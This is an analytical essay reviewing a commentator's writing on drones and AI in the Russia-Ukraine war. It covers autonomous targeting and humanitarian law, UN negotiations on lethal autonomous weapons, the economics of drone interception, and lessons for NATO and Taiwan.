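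A harder problem, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander can hardly weigh the harm to civilians before an attack if the drone will pick its target half an hour later. This is a good argument for adding specific rules, but it doesn't mean armies are operating without any.

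### When only one side obeys

Suppose Ukraine trains its software to spare anyone who looks like a civilian, and Russian soldiers start dressing as civilians. Ukraine could keep the restriction and let some attackers through, or drop it and kill real civilians. Kirichenko and Bendett call this problem "asymmetric compliance" and say campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, have yet to address it. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?* (2025), Kirichenko asks whether Western armies should train AI to attack civilian vehicles that an enemy uses in combat, but doesn't answer.

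The law answers part of the question. A civilian car carrying soldiers into an assault is a lawful target, and so are soldiers in civilian clothes. Soldiers who pose as civilians to kill are breaking the law. Ukraine may therefore attack them, but it must first establish who they are. A pilot who watches armed men climb out of a car near a Ukrainian trench has good grounds to attack, but there are no such grounds when software has only recognised a car.

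An army could therefore let software attack tanks and artillery while leaving cars and people on foot to human pilots. Russian troops could still exploit this limit wherever jamming blocked piloted drones. This restraint would put the army at a disadvantage, but probably a smaller one than if it had to spare either everyone in civilian clothes or no one.

Kirichenko and Bendett conclude that a complete ban on fully autonomous drones is unlikely and that the next best solution is for each state to set its own limits, guided by evolving legal norms. Their main reason is military advantage. Paul Lushenko, an assistant professor at the US Army War College, told them that states think these drones will give them an edge, so a ban is unlikely without some unforeseen crisis. Kirichenko and Bendett add that drones run on cheap hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi, which are hard to restrict,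 and that anyone can run the Chinese AI model DeepSeek on a personal computer.

The point about parts is weaker than it looks, because a treaty can ban a use of something without banning the thing itself. States banned chemical weapons even though chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical. DeepSeek is also a poor example, since it is known for language models, and a drone following a truck needs much smaller image-processing software.

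Military advantage is a serious obstacle to a ban and equally to unilateral limits, which leave the enemy unrestricted. Kirichenko and Bendett reply that democracies need the public to see their use of force as legitimate. Such legitimacy probably matters more to a country choosing to fight abroad than to one under invasion. Ryan told them that most states have strict guidelines on human involvement in targeting, but he expects autonomous targeting to escape control as social media did.

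### A person behind every strike

Several soldiers told Kirichenko that they didn't want software to choose whom to kill. Danylo, a drone pilot in the 108th Territorial Defense Brigade, would let AI guide a drone only after a person had identified the threat. Vasyl, who commands a reconnaissance unit in the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, would use AI in targeting only to guide munitions to coordinates that someone had programmed in advance. He is happier to use it for reconnaissance, where he thinks it could outperform tired or inexperienced people.

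Vasyl's rule is stricter than Danylo's, since it would apparently exclude software that follows a moving vehicle. It isn't necessarily safer, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates will hit whatever is there when it arrives. Much of the support for human control in AI Frontiers and in Kirichenko's War College essay comes from these two men, so their views may not be typical of Ukrainian soldiers. Lexus worried about civilians too, but he thought falling behind Russia would be worse.

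Human approval can also give an operator very little control in practice. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, examined air defence systems, including their role in the shooting down of three airliners and in two friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq. She found that operators often had only seconds to decide and struggled to understand what the system was doing. An FPV pilot who searches for a target himself has far more control than a Hornet operator who confirms one of the software's suggestions.

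Kirichenko also worries that soldiers will depend on the technology and be helpless when it fails, for example because of jammed signals, flat batteries or cyberattacks. Treston Wheat, chief geopolitical officer of the consultancy Insight Forward, gave him examples of enemies who beat advanced technology with simple methods. Al-Qaeda evaded American signals intelligence by using paper messages and couriers, and Hezbollah used fire-suppression blankets to hide its launch sites from Israeli aircraft in 2006.

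This worry applies to Ukraine's drone crews. If recruits can learn the automated functions in hours, as an instructor told Bondar, fewer of them may learn to fly an FPV drone well by hand. Those who don't would have no fallback when the software failed and no practical way to insist on human control.

### Would AI kill fewer civilians?

Wheat nevertheless told Kirichenko that "AI will absolutely reduce civilian casualties." He argues that a commander with many sources of intelligence may miss a detail and order a strike that kills civilians, whereas AI can process all the sources quickly and might catch it. He also expects AI to help weapons distinguish between targets far more effectively. His claim is plausible for mistakes caused by overlooked information, but less so when the information isn't there, as when a camera shows a man in a tracksuit who may or may not be a scout.

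Dorsey and Moffett dispute the general claim. They point out that a precise strike hits what the attacker aimed at, even if that was the wrong target. AI can also produce many more targets. If it halved the number of civilians killed per strike but let an army carry out four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians would die. They cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in the 2026 war in Iran, where American forces used AI in targeting. That figure can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died in the campaign without AI.

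Lushenko worries more about the political consequences. He told Kirichenko in 2024 that Ukrainian officials "better slow down" and train their models to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Otherwise, he said, Ukraine might lose international legitimacy and, with it, American support. His example is Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza, which he says caused a lot of collateral damage and hurt Israel's reputation. Kirichenko adds that an Israeli system called Lavender reportedly identified up to 37,000 people as possible Hamas-linked targets.

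Israel is an awkward example because the United States kept arming it. Ukraine may still have more to lose, since it depends heavily on foreign help and presents itself as the side that respects the law. Lushenko also concedes that whoever can acquire a target first with AI will have an advantage, so slowing down would be hard.

### Is Kirichenko consistent?

Kirichenko ended a 2024 article for CEPA by writing that Ukraine must press on, "no matter the consequences". By that December, he was saying more cautiously that it had "little choice". Read literally, the first statement contradicts the advice he and Bendett gave in February 2025, since a state that ignores the consequences isn't limiting itself. The positions are compatible if Ukraine develops last-mile targeting as fast as it can but still requires a pilot to choose each target. That is close to Danylo's view. It may well be Kirichenko's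 too, but Kirichenko never quite commits to it.

The War College essay is less consistent. Kirichenko writes there that humans will remain in control of battlefield decisions because people will still have to repair, maintain and redeploy the machines. But repairing a drone doesn't involve choosing its target. At the end of the essay he warns that the world may soon let machines decide who lives and dies, and that "there is no going back" after that. He doesn't explain why armies couldn't restore human approval later. He and Bendett had also reported Ukraine's claim that it was using drones without human oversight in 2023. If that claim was true, Ukraine had already let machines make such decisions two years before he wrote the essay.

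### What the United Nations has decided

On 2 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Kirichenko reports Ukraine's abstention without explaining it. Countries that fear Russia may not want to give up a weapon that Russia will keep, though India, Iran and Israel also abstained. The resolution set up a forum for discussion, so voting for it did not mean supporting a ban.

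A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 156 states had backed the text in committee, and it called on the Geneva talks to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but in December 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a separate one on military AI, according to the United Nations.

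The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and mostly set dates for the following year. In September 2026, however, the convention's expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules.

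The parties didn't take that step at their review conference in November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an agreement and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, which is true but doesn't show the law is sufficient. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calling the result a "significant achievement", while activists complained of two more years of delay.

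Kirichenko and Bendett's forecast has held up so far, and the main military powers' resistance fits their explanation. But the consensus rule also matters, since 98 states support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997. Russia could refuse to join, and if Ukraine joined, it would again face asymmetric compliance.

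## Who does he think is ahead, and what should NATO and the United States learn?

Kirichenko's view of who is ahead has changed with the war. In December 2025 he wrote that Russia was winning the drone war, but by June 2026 he thought Ukraine had the upper hand. He treated both leads as temporary. His advice to NATO has changed much less. He wants the alliance to buy cheap weapons in large numbers and learn from the Ukrainians who use them, before Russia and China learn more.

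### Ukraine's speed and Russia's scale

Ukraine had the early lead. In *How the West Can Match Russia in Drone Innovation* (2024), Samuel Bendett, who has sometimes written with Kirichenko, and the AI engineer Jane Pinelis judged that Russia's army and its volunteers had caught up by early 2024. Kirichenko wrote in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (2025) that the advantage was shifting to Russia by the end of 2024. Ukraine's startups, volunteers and army workshops build many different models, which encourages new ideas but makes coordination harder. Russia picks a few models that work and mass-produces them, with parts and designs from China and Iran.

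His main example is Rubicon, a well-funded Russian drone unit that hunts supply vehicles and Ukrainian drone crews. When the crews pull back to survive, Russian operators can move forward and reach further behind Ukrainian lines. Rubicon also trains pilots from other units. Kirichenko wants Ukraine to copy the training and to hunt Russian operators in the same way. He is more cautious than the article's title suggests, and says the drone war hasn't shifted decisively in Russia's favour.

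Heorhii Volkov, the drone commander near Kharkiv, had told him much the same in a 2025 interview for CEPA: "I don't see a decisive technological gap; there's rough parity." He thought Ukraine was quicker to change its methods and Russia was better at mass production, so neither side would keep an advantage for long without scaling it up quickly.

Scaling up new technology is getting harder. In Vilni Media's *Is NATO Prepared for Autonomous Warfare?*, Kirichenko writes that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months before being replaced in 2022, but only four to six weeks by early 2025. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told him that nobody can scale up an innovation in a few months. If both are right, most inventions are out of date before a factory can make many of them. But four to six weeks can't apply to everything, because fibre-optic drones had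 dominated the front for most of a year when Kirichenko interviewed Volkov. It probably describes smaller changes, such as new radio frequencies. Russia's method works well for the few inventions that last.

### Shaheds and the drones that chase them

The Shahed is one of them. Russia began importing it from Iran in 2022 and then built its own version, the Geran-2. A researcher told Rushton (2026), in *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, that Ukraine's air force was reporting around 400 launches a month before the number began to climb steeply in mid-2024, and nearly 7,500 in May 2026. Kasapoğlu counts more than 8,000 for that month, including decoys, in the Hudson Institute report *Ukraine's Drone War*. Russia launched over 700 on a single night in July 2025. Around that time, Kirichenko quoted the Ukrainian drone expert Maria Berlinska in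 CEPA as saying that Russia would soon be able to launch more than 1,000 a day. Russia averaged about 260 a day in May 2026, the record month, but it saves up drones for big raids, so the average doesn't show how large its biggest attack was.

The drones have also become harder to stop. Besides navigating by mobile phone networks, some Shaheds now fly unpredictable routes or carry rear-facing cameras to spot pursuers, according to Kirichenko's *Drone Interceptors Are Now a Priority for Europe* (2025).

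Ukraine counters the Shahed with small, fast interceptor drones that chase it and explode on contact. The best-known model, the Sting, costs around $2,300. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's top general, said interceptors succeeded more than 70% of the time. Heiner Philipp, an engineer who works with Ukrainian volunteers, put the rate at 30–70% in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Revolution Is Forcing Europe to Rethink the Economics of War*. Even on his figures, Ukraine would spend only about $3,300 to $7,700 on interceptors for each Shahed destroyed, not counting radar and crews.

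Kirichenko expects interceptors to need AI for the same reasons that drones at the front do. Russia can jam their video signal, and Lyuba Shipovich told him that Ukraine can't have 700 operators ready for a raid of 700 drones.

Rushton reports that by May 2026 Ukraine's air defences as a whole were stopping around 95% of propeller-driven drones. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching five times as many in July as in June, according to an air force spokesman. These fly at 320–600 km/h, compared with 185 km/h for the Geran-2, according to EPIK's *Infrastructure mission kill* (2026). The Sting reaches about 315 km/h, so it can't catch even the slowest jet drones from behind. By November, Ukraine was intercepting around 60% of the jet-powered Geran-4s and 85–90% of the older types.

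If Russia had launched 7,500 propeller drones in May and Ukraine had stopped 95%, about 375 would have got through. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in August that Russia was making around 3,000 jet drones a month across two models. If Russia launched a month's output and Ukraine stopped 60%, about 1,200 would get through.

The jets cost around $100,000 each, so at that interception rate Russia spends about $250,000 for each one that arrives. Kasapoğlu prices the older Geran-2 at $20,000 to $30,000, which works out to roughly $130,000 to $300,000 for each one that arrives. The jets may therefore not save Russia money compared with the Geran-2, but they do compared with cruise missiles, which EPIK says cost about 20 times as much as the jets. Russia has already used jet drones to close bridges in Kyiv.

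### Can drones break the stalemate?

In November 2023 General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said the war had reached a stalemate and that only a major technological leap could produce a breakthrough. Kirichenko often returns to this view. Both armies could see and hit almost anything that moved, which hurts attackers more because they have to cross open ground. The spread of drones since then has made attacking even harder.

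In June 2026, Kirichenko suggested that mid-range strikes could offer a way out. Ukraine had greatly expanded these strikes, which hit supply routes, air defences and command posts behind the front, but not targets deep inside Russia. He argued that they could weaken the Russians in one sector before Ukrainian troops attacked it, creating "temporary pockets of local dominance." In the failed counteroffensive of 2023, Ukraine had attacked prepared defences without first isolating them or gaining local control of the air. Kirichenko saw early signs of the new method south of Zaporizhzhia, where in May and early June Ukrainian forces had reportedly reversed months of Russian progress, though they took little land.

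Volkov's experience supports part of this. He told Kirichenko that Russian artillery fire fell once Ukraine could strike 30–40 km behind the line, because his crews hit both the guns and the trucks that carried their shells. But an attacking force also has to get past Russian drone crews, and a pilot with a few dozen drones in his cellar can keep fighting for some time after the supply trucks stop coming.

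Kirichenko thought the opportunity would be brief. Russia was already using decoys, hanging nets over highways and posting mobile gun teams along them, but he doubted it could protect all of occupied Ukraine. He wrote that the end of the summer campaigning season might show whether drones could help liberate territory.

Chkhikvadze (2026) wrote in a 5 November opinion piece, *Ukraine rushes to develop defenses against Russian jet-powered drones*, that Russia was not advancing. That is an improvement on June, when Kirichenko said Russia was still advancing on a very limited scale. But Ukraine's drones were already good at stopping Russian advances, and doing so falls short of Kirichenko's test of retaking land. On this evidence, Zaluzhnyi's stalemate still holds, even if Russia's losses have grown.

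Ukraine's wider summer campaign may also have done the country serious harm. For 40 days, it attacked targets such as shipping and warehouses in the hope of ending the war. Knox (2026) reports in *How Ukraine's 40 day summer drone campaign to end the war backfired* that this provoked a devastating Russian response. Russia would probably have escalated to some extent anyway. Syrskyi had said on 4 June that Russia planned to make half of its strike drones jet-powered.

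### Spiderweb and the refineries

Ukraine's most famous long-range attack was Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service smuggled small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks at several bomber bases. In his US Army War College essay, Kirichenko writes that the raid damaged 34% of Russia's long-range bombers and cost Russia $7 billion. These are Ukrainian claims, which he repeats as fact. *The US Must Stop Underestimating Drone Warfare* says that Ukraine destroyed 10% of Russia's bombers, also without giving a source. Both percentages could be right, since a damaged bomber may fly again. In Vilni Media, Kirichenko makes the safer claim that the drones damaged "numerous" bombers.

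Kirichenko's main conclusion is that, whatever the exact count, small drones had reached bases far from the front, so Russia would have to spend much more on guarding them. Many NATO bases are also vulnerable to small drones. He quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who said after visiting a NATO base that four Ukrainian crews could have turned it into "another Pearl Harbor" in 15 minutes from 10 km away.

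The campaign against oil refineries is slower and harder to measure. Kasapoğlu reports that in June 2026 Ukraine hit several refineries in Moscow and disrupted hundreds of civilian flights. Strikes on depots and fuel trucks had also caused a "massive fuel crisis" in occupied Crimea. The main drones in the Moscow attacks cost up to $60,000 each, and Ukraine sent decoys with them to use up Russian missiles. If Russia moves air defences to protect Moscow, it has fewer left for the roads in southern Ukraine, so the refinery strikes may help the mid-range strikes there.

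The strikes continued after the summer. *I saw firsthand how Ukraine could win the war* (2026) describes a drone regiment called RAID preparing to launch at Russia and the occupied regions in mid-September. None of this shows how much less fuel reached Russian troops, which would matter most at the front.

### What he wants NATO to learn

Kirichenko set out his advice in *Military lessons for NATO from the Russia-Ukraine war*, an October 2024 report for the Henry Jackson Society. He argues that NATO must adapt to the technology Ukraine is using, much of it ordinary commercial equipment, as the first large drone war turns into the first "AI-driven war." According to the report's summary, industrial capacity and raw firepower are still necessary alongside drones.

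Much of his advice was about helping Ukraine. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's digital forces eclipse NATO arms*, he urged NATO countries to deliver weapons faster, let Ukraine strike inside Russia and move weapons production to Ukraine. He also complained that Western drones cost three to five times as much as Chinese and Ukrainian ones with similar specifications and were often "glitchy" and hard to repair.

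He writes more about NATO's own forces in his later articles. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in companies founded by Ukrainians, told him that many Western systems arrive in Ukraine unprepared for jamming and that Western procurement is too slow. A deputy commander in Ukraine's 63rd Brigade told UNITED24 Media that his unit can adapt a drone in days if it has cash, but that by the time a government order arrives, the need has changed. One response would be to give NATO units money to buy and modify small drones themselves. That would mean giving up some testing and standardisation, and Volkov says a lack of common standards is already slowing Ukraine down.

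Kirichenko's most persuasive argument concerns the cost of air defence. The reported prices vary a lot, especially for the Shahed.

| Weapon | Reported cost each | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Russian decoy drone | $2,000–10,000 | UNITED24 Media |
| Shahed, propeller-driven | $20,000–30,000 | Kasapoğlu |
| Shahed, propeller-driven | $120,000–150,000 | Zelensky, in UNITED24 Media |
| Jet-powered drone | about $100,000 | EPIK |
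| Sting interceptor | about $2,300 | Rushton |
| IRIS-T missile | $450,000 | Kasapoğlu |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | about $3.7 million | Kasapoğlu |

Kirichenko says that a Geran is worth "only a few thousand" dollars, which fits a decoy but is far too low for an actual Geran. Even so, the missiles used to shoot these drones down cost far more than the drones do. In the first few days of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and its Gulf allies fired nearly 1,000 Patriot missiles at Shaheds, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO*. At $3–4 million each, the missiles cost about $3–4 billion. Even if every missile hit a different drone, those drones cost Iran at most $50 million.

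This price comparison leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. A $4 million missile is worth the price if it saves a power station. The bigger danger is that a country will use up its Patriots on drones and have none left for ballistic missiles, which a Sting can't stop. Cheap interceptors are useful mainly because they help prevent that shortage.

NATO's leaders accept much of this. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, the alliance's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said it couldn't keep using expensive missiles against them (Euromaidan Press' *Taking notes from Ukraine*). A 2026 guest commentary for RUSI warned that without cheap defences NATO could win every engagement and still lose wars. American forces have also learned directly from Ukrainians, who sent interceptors and specialists to help protect US bases in the Gulf. But *US Army shuts down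 specialized drone warfare unit as lawmakers raise concerns* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports that the army is closing an experimental drone unit less than a year after creating it. The closure fits Kirichenko's complaint, though it doesn't prove that the army has stopped learning.

### The case for aircraft and artillery

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, agrees that NATO urgently needs better defences against drones but disagrees about what it should attack with. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, he argues that relying on massed small drones would suit Russia, which has the best counter-drone defences in the world and years of practice against Ukraine. Only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets, and those that do benefit from minefields, artillery and missiles, which slow the Russians down or force them to spread out. If NATO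 bought drones instead of these weapons, its drones would do worse than Ukraine's.

Bronk would rather spend the money on destroying Russia's air defences so that NATO's aircraft could operate freely. A guided bomb costs $20,000 to $30,000, about the same as the lower estimates for a Shahed, and can destroy a command post or factory. One jet can drop several in a single flight. Cheap drones would help by jamming radars and drawing fire.

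He also pointed out in 2025 that Ukraine was slowly losing ground despite being among the best in the world at using drones. That point is weaker if Russia has stopped advancing, but Ukraine has yet to show that drones can win much land back. His own argument is weak on the air campaign, because the bombs are cheap only once aircraft can get near the target, and their price doesn't include the aircraft. His recent example is Israel's campaign against Iran, whose air defences were much weaker than Russia's. If NATO failed to break through in the first weeks, it might be fighting a war much more like Ukraine's.

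Kirichenko is closer to Bronk than some of his headlines suggest. He calls FPVs "force multipliers, not substitutes" in Vilni Media and says they work best with artillery. But he also quotes the retired general Mick Ryan, who says traditional models of land warfare are "largely obsolete", which Bronk would surely reject. Some Ukrainians share Bronk's worry. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Rethinking European Security in the Face of the Russian Threat* (2025) advises Europe to avoid "an excessive focus on drones" and says armoured vehicles and ballistic missiles are still needed.

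### Taiwan and the AI race

Kirichenko thinks Taiwan would face mass drone attacks from the first hours of a Chinese invasion, and he wants it to build interceptors in large numbers and protect its infrastructure. He also worries that China is learning from Russia's war. Bendett told him that China supplies drone components and studies how Russia uses them. In CEPA, Kirichenko goes further and says, without offering direct evidence, that Russian footage of drone attacks is "very likely" to reach joint Russian and Chinese technical teams.

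He concedes that not every lesson from Ukraine applies to Taiwan. Bronk (2025), in *America's Drone Delusion*, thinks few of them do. Ukraine's drones work well along a static, thinly held front where neither side controls the air. A war over Taiwan would depend much more on ships, aircraft and long-range missiles. Bronk also notes that China, which has the world's largest drone industry, is giving priority to crewed aircraft and warships. The Taiwan Strait is more than 100 km wide, and Volkov considers 20 km the most dependable range for his strike drones. Taiwanese crews could use such drones against troops landing on a beach, but American forces would need something much larger and more expensive to reach the fight from their bases.

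AEI's *The Future of War* takes a position between the two. It expects the opening of a war between the United States and China to look very different from Ukraine, with stealth aircraft and modern ships, but asks how long either side's expensive weapons would last. If they ran out within weeks, the side that could keep making cheap ones would have an advantage. Bronk is probably right about the first month of such a war, though Kirichenko may be right by the sixth. But Taiwan would need to get cheap weapons at a low price, and UNITED24 Media reports that the American company Anduril sold it 291 long-range drones for more than $1 million each, including training and support.

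Kirichenko expects a conflict over Taiwan to speed up an AI arms race that is already under way. He is less specific than Bendett and Pinelis about how the United States should compete without abandoning its safeguards. The Pentagon doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires developers to show that they have minimised the risk of unintended attacks. In 2024 it lacked the staff and facilities to test AI systems properly. If war came before that changed, it would have to use untested weapons or fight without them. Bendett and Pinelis therefore want the United States to invest in testing now.

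### Made with Chinese parts

Both armies depend on China. Ukraine says China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, while Ukrainian manufacturers told The Cipher Brief that up to 65% of the components in their drones are Chinese. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavics to Ukraine but not to Russia. In December, however, the Taipei Times (2025) reported that China seemed largely happy to keep supplying both sides. China may be restricting finished drones more tightly than parts.

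Kirichenko quotes US Senator Lindsey Graham as saying that Putin's war machine would stop without China, and much of Ukraine's drone production might stop without China too. NATO has the same problem, since Chinese inputs dominate its members' supply chains for small multirotor drones, according to RUSI (2025). Kirichenko's advice to buy cheap drones in large numbers therefore works best in a war that China stays out of. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to find other motors, sensors and batteries, and its drones would probably cost much more than the ones he admires in Ukraine.
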